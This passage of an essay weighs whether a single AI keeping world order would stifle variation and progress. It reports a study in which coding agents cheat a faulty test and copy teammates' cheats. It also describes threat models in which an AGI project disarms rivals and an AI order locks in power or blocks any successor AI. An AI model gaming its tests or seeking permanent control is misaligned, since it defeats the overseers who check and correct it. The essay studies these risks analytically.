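For the computing budget, the change that worked was adding an agent to direct the others, which made the team more like a single system. At the clinic, common instructions were enough, and the agents stayed separate. The last column suggests that much of the teams' disadvantage came from a lack of shared rules. It does not prove that separate agents are better, because the single agent might also have improved with the same instructions.

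These tasks also had clear goals, and the agents only had to divide a known resource sensibly, without discovering anything new. The results support the idea that a central arbiter could allocate water or airspace well, but they don't show whether it would detect that its standard for a good allocation was wrong.

Using many agents gives little protection against shared mistakes if they all run the same model. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine copies of a model each decided separately where to send a request. Groups running the model Sol completed an average of 5.12 of eight jobs when every copy saw the same number, and 7.25 when each copy saw a different number. With different numbers, the copies no longer all chose the same option, though the overall share of requests going to the first option hardly changed. The trivial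 difference in numbers also helped Gemini, but not Haiku, which picked the same option every time.

Agents can also copy bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program to pass a set of tests, but one test was faulty, and a program could pass it only by cheating in a way the instructions forbade. In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94 per cent of agents that had seen the system accept a teammate's cheat.

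Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, about a third of the agents who saw one still cheated. In another experiment, telling agents in a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying only from 96 to 68 per cent. If an AI arbiter corrected a bad ruling, people might likewise keep following the original, although people have reasons to object that these agents lacked.

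Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of only six others. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But on a second problem, every agent in these networks followed the rule. Warnings from honest agents also cut the share of agents cheating after three rounds from 30 to 12 per cent. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test.

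Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A population that included such a model would have had an agent that reported the fault. But no single model is a safe choice for every role, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a rival from OpenAI. Differences in how the models were trained seem to protect against a shared error more than the number of agents does.

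### The run of results in mathematics

Reliance on a few AI systems has not yet stopped progress in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a year was four. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's Claude models, solved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

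Counterexamples to conjectures do not explain the surge, though finding one can be easier than developing a theory. Among the top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

One AI system has produced a wide range of results in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released its results on 372 open problems from most areas of the field. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63 per cent of the results solve the problem completely and another 27 per cent solve special cases. The model used about three hours of ordinary computing time on each. It had tried some 4,000 problems, so it made no progress on about nine in ten.

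Mathematics suits a single system unusually well. A model can try many approaches to a problem, and a program such as Lean can check a finished proof step by step. The variation happens inside one system, and a proof's acceptance depends on logic rather than a patron's opinion, so an unpopular proof that passes the check does not need a ruler in another country to protect it.

There was also rivalry. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about calculations that use only addition and multiplication. It says that one particular function of an n × n table of numbers, called the permanent, needs more steps than any polynomial in n. Anthropic proved that the number of steps grows at least as fast as

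exp(c (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c, while OpenAI's version has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Since a polynomial nᵏ equals exp(k log n), any power of log n above 1 is enough.

Two AI companies published proofs of VP≠VNP about four hours apart, according to 张 (2026), in the Chinese newspaper report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. The report describes the proofs as similar in some ideas but different in key steps. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also thought the techniques looked alike. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) explains that both proofs compress the calculation and then use diagonalisation, one of the oldest methods in the field. A month earlier, each company had refuted another central conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

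If either company had given up on VP ≠ VNP, the world would probably still have had a proof within hours. The second laboratory therefore added little to this discovery directly, but it may have mattered much more indirectly, because each company might have spent less on mathematics without a competitor. Rulers in Hoffman's model of European warfare likewise spend heavily only when a rival gives them a reason to. We cannot tell how large this effect was on the two companies, because no one has observed a laboratory without competitors.

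Even if rivalry was essential, it did not require separate countries. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American companies, and they learn from much of the same published research. Their rivalry is closer to competition among firms in nineteenth-century America than to the rivalry between France and England. An arbiter that kept the peace between countries could leave this kind of competition alone.

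People outside the two companies also benefited. Aaronson reports that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for a classic problem about networks and credited the main ideas to an OpenAI model. They checked and simplified the argument themselves. A few systems can serve many independent researchers, as long as the researchers choose their own questions.

### From narrower work to slower progress

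Nearly all the famous problems that AI has solved were proposed by people in many countries over many decades. The results show that AI is extremely good at answering questions that mathematicians already thought were important, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a few AI systems would come up with equally good questions. Hao and colleagues raise the same concern about the natural sciences, where they think AI has so far done more to solve known problems than to open new fields.

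Narrower work isn't always worse. Scientists may drop unpromising topics as Go players drop weak openings, and Hao and colleagues accept that overlapping research can help scientists confirm results and reach practical solutions sooner. If AI made research on the favoured topics twice as productive, that gain would far outweigh the loss from a 4.63 per cent narrower range. Repetitive metaphors are an even less direct measure of progress than the range of research topics. None of these studies estimates how much invention a society loses when its writing or research becomes more alike.

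A remarkable six months in mathematics could be the start of lasting progress or an early lead that fades, like that of the fully connected groups in Derex and Boyd's remedy game. The new proofs should at least give researchers more to work with. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for OpenAI's 372 results, but he expected practical uses to follow once mathematicians understood the ideas in them.

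The success in mathematics is least informative about morals and politics, where no program can check an answer. If a billion people ask a chatbot whether a marriage law is fair and get the same opinion, fewer of them may want to try a different law. So far, researchers have measured how similar the answers are, but not whether fewer people try something different.

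## What the record implies for a world kept in order by one AI

No past society was much like the river case, in which one AI settles every dispute between countries and prevents every war but bans no customs. Parts of the record may still apply. The table lists each mechanism that seems to have helped Europe, what it depended on, and what would remain of it in the river case.

| Mechanism | What it depended on | Under one AI-kept order |
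|---|---|---|
| Exit | A ruler across the border who could refuse to return a fugitive | People can leave a country but not the arbiter's jurisdiction |
| Several patrons | Patrons who judged independently | Survives if funders do not all rely on the same AI |
| Yardstick comparison | Visible differences, and people able to act on them | Survives between countries, but there is no second arbiter to compare with |
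| Selection of better institutions | Badly run states losing cities, people or money | Conquest ends; migration, elections and copying remain |
| Pressure from rivals | Rulers' fear of defeat, firms' fear of losing customers | Military pressure ends; commercial and scientific rivalry can continue |

The ability to escape a bad rule by leaving would suffer most, because the arbiter would also rule on extradition disputes. Suppose it decided that a labour contract signed in one country binds the worker in every other. A worker who ran away would face the same ruling wherever he went, much as escaped slaves in the northern states faced the Fugitive Slave Act after 1850.

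A world with only one military power could still have several sources of funding. Inventors in nineteenth-century America lived under a single government and could go from one investor to the next. The danger is that funders come to share one judgement, as they would if a thousand foundations all used the same model to rank their applicants. The AI that keeps order would also have its own reason to refuse any project, anywhere, to build a better AI that might replace it.

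Comparison between countries might even improve, because an arbiter could collect the same statistics everywhere and publish them. But nobody could see how people fared under a different arbiter. People could compare its rulings on property or parenthood only with the past or with what they imagined.

Selection by conquest would stop. Schönholzer and Weese's figures suggest that it improved government in Europe's cities, so this would be a loss. However, most of this selection has already stopped. Very few states have disappeared through conquest since 1945, and technology has advanced quickly since then, though the Cold War kept governments afraid of one another for much of that time.

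Commercial rivalry matters more to a peaceful world than military rivalry, and whether it survives depends on how the order begins. If governments set up the arbiter by treaty, several AI companies could keep competing under it. But if one AI project created the order by getting ahead of everyone else, it would have no close competitors at the start.

### How the first AGI project could become a world government

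Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do any task at least as well as a person. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short work-in-progress note by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how the first project to build AGI might end up ruling the world.

The project would first have to decide whose instructions the AI follows when its written rules are unclear or need changing. The obvious choice is the project's own board, which would then control this system and every later one it helped build. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, which researchers call an intelligence explosion, the project might have a system far beyond human ability while everyone else was still catching up. The project could then automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a comparable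 AI. Nobody could force its leaders to hand power back, though they could still choose to.

The likelihood of this depends on how fast the improvement is, how long it lasts, and how much the project relies on outside suppliers. A government could take control of a company in its country before the company became too strong. Other countries could threaten war or withhold the components needed to make computer chips. These threats would be less effective against a group of governments, because the group might contain the whole supply chain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that at most one party could win such a race, and that a winning state could turn a world of independent states into a hierarchy.

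Perhaps no AI developer will gain a long lead. The nearly simultaneous proofs of VP ≠ VNP suggest that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was far ahead in that part of mathematics. Training a new model takes months, which limits how many rounds of improvement a leader can complete before the others catch up. Weaker competitors could also combine against the strongest, as European states did against Napoleon. The world might then have many AI systems of roughly equal strength.

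Having many systems would be safer in one way. If one had bad values, the others might contain it, and developers could learn from the failure before building the next. A single ruling system would need good values from the start. But competition would favour the systems that put the most effort into growing and the least into what people want, just as war favoured states that were good at war. If attack is much easier than defence, a single bad system among hundreds could also do enormous damage. The case for many systems is therefore strongest while developers are unsure how to give an AI good values, because that is when second attempts are most useful. Variation is a weaker reason to want many systems, since rival companies' models already give such similar answers.

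If their scenario is worth taking seriously, MacAskill and Hadshar tentatively prefer a project run jointly by several democratic governments, under rules that expire after a set number of years. They would leave other countries out of the governing body but give them large benefits and assurances. Part of their reasoning is that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number of people represented by 10⁸, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it only by about ten. But the number of people represented is a poor measure of variation, because a hundred million people with the same schools, laws and news may try fewer ways of life than ten small countries would.

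### How AI could remove the usual causes of change

Past rulers often wanted their institutions to last forever, but failed to achieve this. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) identifies four common reasons they failed and argues that advanced AI could remove all four.

Foreign countries can bring down a dictatorship by defeating it in war, as happened to Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. They can also bring one down by example. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A world government would have no foreign countries to fight or be compared with. To keep it that way, it might have to stop unauthorised space travel, because settlers beyond its reach could build a rival.

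Rulers also grow old and die, and their successors want different things. Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg calculated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Either way, an AI need not age, and its owners could keep copies in many places.

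New technology changes what people value. Farming led people to accept more hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end once people had invented every major technology. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that, even before then, any invention would let a weak group overtake an institution that already controlled most of the world's AI.

Finally, rebellions often succeed because soldiers or officials change sides, but AI soldiers that shared the government's goals would not. Without their help, a rebellion would face a far stronger opponent. The government would have enough AIs to assign one to watch each person, though Finnveden and colleagues think stability would need much less surveillance.

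The institution's goals would also have to survive. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing them in a mind instead of a text. When a new dilemma arose, the institution could start a fresh copy of its original AI, explain the facts and ask for a ruling. It could also let many copies vote, so that the rest outvoted any copy whose values had drifted. If each of five copies has an independent 10 per cent chance of drifting, the chance that at least three of them drift is

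10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009,

or slightly less than 1 per cent. The same sum gives an unusual project's chance of approval when five reviewers each like it with probability 0.1 and the majority decides. A vote that filters out random errors will filter out rare good ideas as well. It will not filter out a mistake in the original AI, because every copy shares it.

An institution that still feared drift could prohibit the thinking that might cause it. Finnveden and colleagues point out that even an incoherent set of values might last "simply by preventing philosophical progress". The most cautious institution could also halt technological progress. Stagnation, which Mill feared as a side effect of good order, would then be a way of achieving stability.

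Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such institutions are feasible, and say little about how likely they are. They assume that developers will learn to give AI systems the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. They are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, partly because a society could achieve it by stagnating completely. They also think some stability would be good. For example, a lasting institution could protect basic rights while staying open to change through voting or moral reflection.

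They do not present their list of four causes as complete, and it leaves out persuasion, which brought about much of past moral reform. British abolitionists needed no invasion, royal death or coup to win over Parliament. An order kept by one AI could therefore go on improving morally if its rules could change when people changed their minds. It is uncertain whether such an order would allow this. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution that aims to keep power, obey its people and leave their beliefs alone. If a new technology led the people to want a different institution, the existing one would have to give up one of those aims.

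### The case for a single order

Extinction would end all progress, so a world order that made extinction much less likely might be worth a large loss of variation. Jebari and Adler (2025) argue in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* that global institutions able to settle disputes would lower the risk of extinction. They would make war between great powers less likely. They would also reduce the arms races that lead governments to take risks even in peacetime. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, accidentally released anthrax in 1979. Finally, they would help countries cooperate against shared dangers, unlike in the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments hoarded tests and protective equipment.

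Even a modest reduction in risk adds up over time. Jebari and Adler cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If that risk stayed the same, humanity's chance of surviving ten centuries would be

(5/6)¹⁰ = 0.16.

If a world order halved the risk in each century, the chance would be

(11/12)¹⁰ = 0.42.

On these figures, a united world would be the better choice if it achieved more than about 39 per cent as much as a divided world that also survived. The halving is only an illustration, since Jebari and Adler say the size of the reduction is hard to predict. The calculation also leaves out new risks, such as a ruling AI with bad values that nobody could remove.

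Jebari and Adler's argument does not require one AI, or even one government. They consider arrangements ranging from a voluntary union of states to a world state with a monopoly on force. They treat these as much the same for preventing extinction, but the arrangements differ enormously in their effects on variation. Jebari and Adler answer objections about whether such a system would reduce risk enough, last, arrive in time or be possible, but they do not discuss whether it would stagnate.

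Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gives a more specific reason for central control. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, Bostrom argues, some people would have used one, and no country could have kept the secret for long.

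The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop every dangerous individual, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

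If he is right, the advantage of having several patrons can become a disadvantage. An inventor with a sound but strange idea needs only one patron to back it, but so does someone who plans to make a plague at home. Where one mistake could kill a billion people, it makes sense to let a single authority block a project.

Bostrom also concedes that much of the worry about unity is justified. He writes that global governance could reduce useful competition and diversity between states and create a single point of failure. If a bad ideology captured a world government, that government "might never allow experiments with alternatives" that would reveal a better way. People under constant surveillance might become more conventional, even if no law restricted their opinions.

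His argument supports giving the authority only the powers to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes between states that could otherwise end in devastation. An arbiter with only those powers would leave most river disputes to the countries concerned and would have no reason to rule on marriage. The safety argument therefore supports an AI with narrow powers much more strongly than one that settles everything.

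A world kept in order by one AI would also have ordinary benefits. Governments spent about 2.4 trillion dollars on their armed forces in 2023, according to Jebari and Adler, and much of that money could be spent on other things. Inventors could sell to the whole world, and talented people could move more easily, as they did when European regions came under one ruler.

An AI might be a better experimenter than Europe's states were. They never tried their policies on randomly chosen towns or recorded the results in the same way, which is why historians still argue about what worked. An AI could do both in places that volunteered, and it could test thousands of designs for a pump or a battery before anybody built one. Technical progress would then depend much less on political division. Experiments would help less with a new kind of family law, because the AI would also have to decide what counts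 as success.

### Why techniques are easier to check than values

People judge a moral rule partly by reflecting on it and discussing it. An AI that advises everybody would influence both, so it could change how people judge the rule as well as the rule itself. Its advice would not affect the results of some tests of technology, such as measuring how much water a pump raises.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI can do this. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. They then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot that tried to change their judgement, arguing for leniency if they had given a high rating and for strictness if they had given a low one. In other cases a second chatbot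 kept to non-moral topics.

| Average rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Non-moral conversation | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude that people did not notice the influence, though equal ratings are only indirect evidence of that. The sample was small and young, and only 26 people contributed to the strictness row. Extreme ratings also tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, and the comparison cases could not reveal this problem because they started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this explanation. Views on how severely to punish the acts changed less consistently. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot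 designed to persuade can move moral judgements, but not that ordinary chatbots do so by accident.

Influence that people don't notice is hard to tell apart from learning. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, counts a change of mind as genuine moral learning if the person reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view is authentically their own. These criteria are sensible for a single conversation, but a person who was influenced without noticing might also feel that the new view was their own. The effect could also build up over time. *Reactive Writers* (2026) warns that developers are likely to train future models on text that people wrote with AI help, which could entrench the biases of earlier models.

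An AI could also slow moral change without trying to persuade anybody, simply by being faithful to what its users used to want. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people who each have a personal assistant. Let V be a person's values, M the assistant's picture of them, and E the values that would suit current conditions. Leaving out random exploration and the influence of neighbours, each step changes them by

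change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V),

change in M = λ(V − M).

Here w is how quickly people learn from experience, α how strongly the assistant pulls them towards its picture of them, and λ how quickly it updates that picture. If conditions change at a steady speed v, people's values eventually trail behind by

(v/w) × (1 + α/λ).

With α at 0.2 and λ at 0.05, people trail five times as far behind as they would without the assistant. If the assistant learns ten times faster, they trail only 1.4 times as far. People may not notice that they are behind, because in this model they trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. If institutions depend on people's values, they slow down too, which Tomašev and colleagues call double stagnation.

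The model describes personal assistants, not one AI that governs everyone. A version in which the developer adds its own fixed values comes closer to the second case. Those values pull every community towards the same point, even when the communities have little influence on one another.

The model also rests on the assumption that values suited to current conditions are better. If conditions came to reward persecution, an assistant would protect people by holding them to their older views. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this. It means that slower moral change is sometimes an advantage.

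The contrast between techniques and values is one of degree. An AI that shapes what people want also influences which machines they think of building, since someone who has never wanted a quiet street won't ask for a quieter engine. Moral rules also meet some resistance that no adviser controls. Slaves ran away no matter what their owners wrote about how happy they were, and an AI would probably find it harder to persuade people that a practice is acceptable when it hurts them than when they only watch it.

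Having many AI systems would not alone solve the problem. Each government could use its own system to win over its citizens, and the public argument that moral reform depends on might suffer as much as under one AI. But foreigners who had not heard the same advice could still judge a country's customs, as foreigners once judged Descartes and Newton. A single AI might advise everyone, which would leave no such outsiders.

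### Could enforced cooperation make people less cooperative?

An AI that makes people behave well could also change which kinds of people prosper. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two people do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, but each is tempted to cheat. In the paper's example, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

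Some players are selfish and always cheat if they can. Others are conditional cooperators, who prefer to cooperate if they expect the same in return, but nobody can see which type a stranger is. Without AI, conditional cooperators cooperate only if they make up at least half the population. Ao and Wu let everyone choose between an ordinary AI agent and a "moral" one that cannot cheat. Everyone can see which agent a stranger uses, so choosing the moral one makes a promise to cooperate believable. With this choice, some cooperation is possible once conditional cooperators make up more than a sixth of the population.

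Suppose conditional cooperators make up 40 per cent of the population. In equilibrium, 70 per cent of them use the moral AI. They then earn 1.31 on average, compared with 1 if no moral AI existed. But selfish people earn 2.12, because they can cheat opponents whose AI will not cheat back. If the more successful type gradually becomes more common, the share of conditional cooperators falls towards a sixth, and at that point nobody uses the moral AI.

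This result depends on selfish people being free to keep an AI that cheats, as in a world where some countries accept an AI arbiter and others stay out and exploit them. If people can refuse to deal with users of ordinary AI, there is an equilibrium in which everybody uses the moral AI and earns 3, so selfish people lose their advantage. Other equilibria still favour selfish people.

One AI that bound everyone would stop the erosion in the same way, so the model, if anything, supports making such an order universal. But if everyone had to cooperate, cooperative people would have no advantage either. Their numbers could dwindle for other reasons without anyone noticing until the order failed. Ao and Wu have no data on real people, so we don't know how far AI would change anyone's character.

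### Where the comparison with empires fails

An order kept by one AI would have some advantages over the old empires. The Chinese empire drew millions of young people away from other work by examining them for government posts, which an AI would not need to do. The AI could also do much of the inventing itself, whereas emperors depended on the ingenuity of their subjects. Song China made its advances without either advantage.

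Other differences make the AI's mistakes more dangerous than an empire's. Empires always had outsiders, and every empire eventually fell. When the Han dynasty collapsed, people tried other arrangements, whether or not anyone had planned to. An order that lasted a million years would give people no such chance, so even a small flaw could do far more harm than the worst emperor did.

Emperors could not see or control most of what their subjects did, and this may be the most important difference between them and an AI arbiter. China's emperors had few officials for the size of the population, so clans and villages settled many disputes in their own way. Much of the variety within empires survived because nobody had the means to remove it. An AI arbiter could have the means, and local differences would then last only if its rules protected them.

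## What preserving variation under one order would require

The evidence on Europe, group experiments and moral reform suggests that rules protecting local differences from an AI arbiter would have to meet six requirements. Each replaces something that independent states used to provide, mostly by accident, and none involves armed states.

| Requirement | What independent states provided | How it could fail under one order |
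|---|---|---|
| A narrow remit for the order-keeper | No ruler could decide every question | Almost any custom can pass for a threat to peace |
| Real exit | A ruler across the border who could refuse to return a fugitive | Leaving is legal, but leavers have no money, skills or destination |
| Room to found new communities | Free cities, colonies and thinly governed borderlands | Existing polities own all the land |
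| Independent sources of advice | Experts trained in rival courts, churches and universities | Every adviser runs on the same model |
| Visible comparison of results | Travellers, exiles and foreign books | The arbiter publishes only the statistics it considers relevant |
| A way to revise the order itself | Conquest, collapse and foreign example | Only the arbiter can approve changes to its own powers |

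### Frameworks for many communities

The philosopher Robert Nozick described an order with several of these features in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked readers to imagine that anyone could create a new world and move there. People would stay only in communities that suited them at least as well as any alternative, so a community that mistreated a valued member would lose them. The nearest real-world substitute, Nozick proposed, is a framework in which people may found any community that others will freely join. A community may ban alcohol, share all its property or obey a priest. The central authority settles disputes between communities, stops them from attacking one another and enforces each person's right to leave.

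Nozick thought people differ too much for one society to suit everybody, and that nobody knows enough to design the best one in advance. He therefore preferred "filter devices", which produce many candidate societies and discard the failures. This is variation and selection again, with selection happening mostly through emigration. Emigration removes only faults that drive people out, so it would have done little for Swiss women when they could not vote.

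Chandran Kukathas asks even less of the centre in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He pictures society as islands in a sea of mutual toleration, with the state as an umpire that enforces no theory of justice. He holds that communities have authority over their members because the members acquiesce, and that members remain free to leave however much they would lose by leaving. They can lose everything they have. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that Hutterites expelled from their colony for joining another church had no claim to a share of the colony's property. A right to leave on those terms puts very little pressure on a community to treat its members well.

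In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, Ramsahoye (2026) applies Nozick's framework to a world with AGI and pays more attention to the borders between communities. Ramsahoye classifies such worlds by how well cultures preserve their own way of life and how easily people and ideas move between them.

| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| Cultures preserve themselves | Separate cultures that trap their members | Many distinct cultures in contact |
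| Cultures lose their identity | Stagnation, with no help from outside | One culture spreads everywhere |

Ramsahoye wants many distinct cultures in contact, with borders open enough to allow movement and moral progress but closed enough to prevent one culture from taking over. Aaron Aggarwal explains in a subsection of the article that barriers against takeover also trap people. A community that blocks foreign propaganda will probably also block the news that life is better elsewhere.

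Borders can be stricter about entry than exit, though. In the Åland Islands, a Swedish-speaking part of Finland, people generally need local domicile to buy land or vote in local elections. Newcomers can get it after living there for five years if they know Swedish, and anyone may leave. This arrangement is partly the work of an outside arbiter, the League of Nations, which awarded the islands to Finland in 1921 on condition that Finland protect their language and customs. Such a border works better for people than for ideas, because a filter that blocks only manipulation would have to distinguish it from persuasion.

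New communities also need land, and Ramsahoye points out that existing states own most of it. Ramsahoye considers charter cities, new settlements with many of their own laws, the closest thing to a right to found a society. That right is currently weak. Honduras passed a law allowing such settlements in 2013, and one called Próspera opened on the island of Roatán, but the country repealed the law in 2022. Próspera's investors responded with an international claim for almost $11 billion. An AI arbiter would have to decide cases like this. Every experiment would depend on the next election if the arbiter always ruled for the host country, but investors could keep powers that local voters wanted back if it always ruled for the founders.

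### Planning for disagreement that lasts

Many proposals for making AI safe involve finding one set of values to give it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, think this aim rests on a doubtful assumption, that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree. They would rather plan for permanent disagreement. For example, some cultures think equal shares are fair, while others divide by need, effort or rank, and more information may not lead them to agree. Rival parties in a parliament can still pass laws without sharing values because they follow the same procedures.

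Leibo and colleagues propose that AI systems should take account of the setting in which they act and keep learning from approval and disapproval. Their proposal would also let communities adjust the norms of the systems they use, within wider limits. It would divide authority over the systems among users, developers, platforms and regulators, so that no single group becomes strong enough to threaten the rest.

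In the river case, an arbiter built on these lines would look for a settlement both countries could accept, and might rule differently on a similar river elsewhere. That would weaken a world court's habit of treating like cases alike, which is one of the main ways unity leads to uniformity. Leibo and colleagues also argue that a system which has to work in every setting falls back on bland behaviour acceptable in the least forgiving one. A world arbiter with a single standard might likewise favour whatever ruling offended the fewest governments.

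They allow for one base model that each community adapts. This would be cheap, but a mistake in the base model could reach every community. A more fundamental difficulty is that a peaceful settlement tends to accommodate whoever can cause the most trouble. They mention that the US government had to enforce school desegregation after 1954 against people who hated it. An arbiter concerned only with keeping the peace might have left the schools segregated, because Black children had much less power to cause trouble than white voters did.

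### Keeping the order provisional

If disagreement may last for centuries, it would be rash to choose a final form of society now. In *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), William MacAskill suggests aiming for a viatopia, an intermediate society on track for a near-best future, whatever that might be. He compares humanity to lost travellers who climb to higher ground before they know where they are going. He distrusts blueprints for utopia because later generations have found so many of them horrifying. But he thinks that solving the most urgent problems one by one gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once.

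A viatopia would have things that are useful whatever people later decide they want, such as wealth, knowledge and a low risk of catastrophe. It would keep many futures possible and encourage people to reflect on their values. MacAskill's provisional list also includes enough stability that a viatopia's structures "cannot be easily overturned". This is harder to reconcile with keeping options open, because a society whose rules for reflection were mistaken would need some way to overturn them.

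The longer this stage lasts, the more dangerous such a mistake becomes. In 2018 MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating their values for 10,000 years. Some researchers now think weeks or months might be enough, because AI could do most of the thinking. Torges (2026) objects, in the ForeWord newsletter essay *How long is the long reflection?*, that this confuses learning with becoming. Learning means forming more accurate beliefs, and AI can greatly speed it up. Becoming means changing what one values and how one decides, which Torges thinks takes experience and practice on the timescale of a human life.

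Suppose an AI simulates a thousand years of your reflection and reports that you would come to value a particular crystal above everything else. You do not value the crystal now, and the report gives you no reason to start. You could let the simulated self decide for you, but that would still be your choice, and you would have to live in a world built for someone else's values. Torges argues that even people who believe in moral facts face a version of this problem, since knowing what is right does not always make a person want to do it.

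The chatbot experiment in Hong Kong found that AI can change some moral judgements quickly, so Torges's argument is more convincing as a claim about changes that people work through for themselves. It implies that an order kept by AI would have to leave moral questions open for generations, even if it answered most factual questions within a year.

A long period of interim government would require a lot of trust. MacAskill and Hadshar's Forethought note cites Intelsat, through which governments shared communications satellites, as an example of temporary rules. Intelsat began under interim agreements in 1964, and permanent ones replaced them in 1973. The American member started with about 61 per cent of the votes, but the permanent rules limited each member to 40 per cent. This precedent is encouraging, but other countries could have built their own satellites, and they might have no such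 alternative to a ruling AI.

MacAskill and Hadshar would also give each member country a fixed share of the votes. If votes followed population, a country could seize control by creating digital citizens or raising children with artificial wombs and robots. If each country had one vote, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as many votes per person as the United States. Fixed shares avoid both problems at first, but Forethought acknowledges that they could become badly out of proportion as populations change.

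Temporary rules also have to survive each renewal. If leaders had a 5 per cent chance of making themselves permanent whenever a ten-year agreement ran out, the chance that the order remained open after 300 years would be

0.95³⁰ = 0.21.

With a 1 per cent chance at each renewal, it would be 74 per cent. Even this assumes that the danger stays constant. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* describes how a short period of entrenchment can turn into a longer one, a process it calls "lock-in escape velocity". For example, a world government with ten secure years could use them to secure the next fifty.

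### A community that raises children apart from their parents

Suppose 3,000 adults want to raise their children in communal houses. From six weeks old, the children would sleep there in the care of trained staff and see their parents for a few hours a day. The adults think this would free women from most childcare and make children less selfish. Most people elsewhere think it is wrong to separate babies from their parents every night.

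The founders first need land and a host country willing to let them use it under their own family law. A neighbouring country asks the AI arbiter to forbid the plan. An arbiter with narrow powers would refuse to hear the complaint, because the houses threaten nobody outside the community. The neighbour could still claim that the plan violates minimum protections for children. An outside panel, chosen by lot from several countries, would judge this claim so that the arbiter does not decide the limits of its own powers.

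The minimum protections would rule out killing, torture, mutilation, forced labour and confinement, and require medical care and enough schooling to live elsewhere. For any other practice, the panel could ask whether a child could undo its effects as an adult. A strange diet or an unusual religion would usually pass this test, but surgery on healthy children would not. The communal houses are a hard case because nobody can be sure what harm they might do to an infant. The panel might allow them only if parents can take their children home any night and outside doctors examine the children regularly.

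Adults who change their minds about living in a community need money and somewhere to go. If 2 per cent of the adults leave each year and each receives a year's average income, the payments cost roughly 2 per cent of the community's annual income. A fund that all polities pay into would be better, because a community that bore the whole cost would have a reason to make leaving harder. Several countries would also have to agree in advance to admit people who leave.

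Children cannot use a right to leave until they know there is somewhere else to live. Nozick admitted that children raise special problems for his framework, since parents may not want them to hear about other communities. Kukathas accepts that his archipelago could include communities that deny children schooling or ordinary medical care. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school at about fourteen, but Justice William Douglas objected that the court should also have heard from the children.

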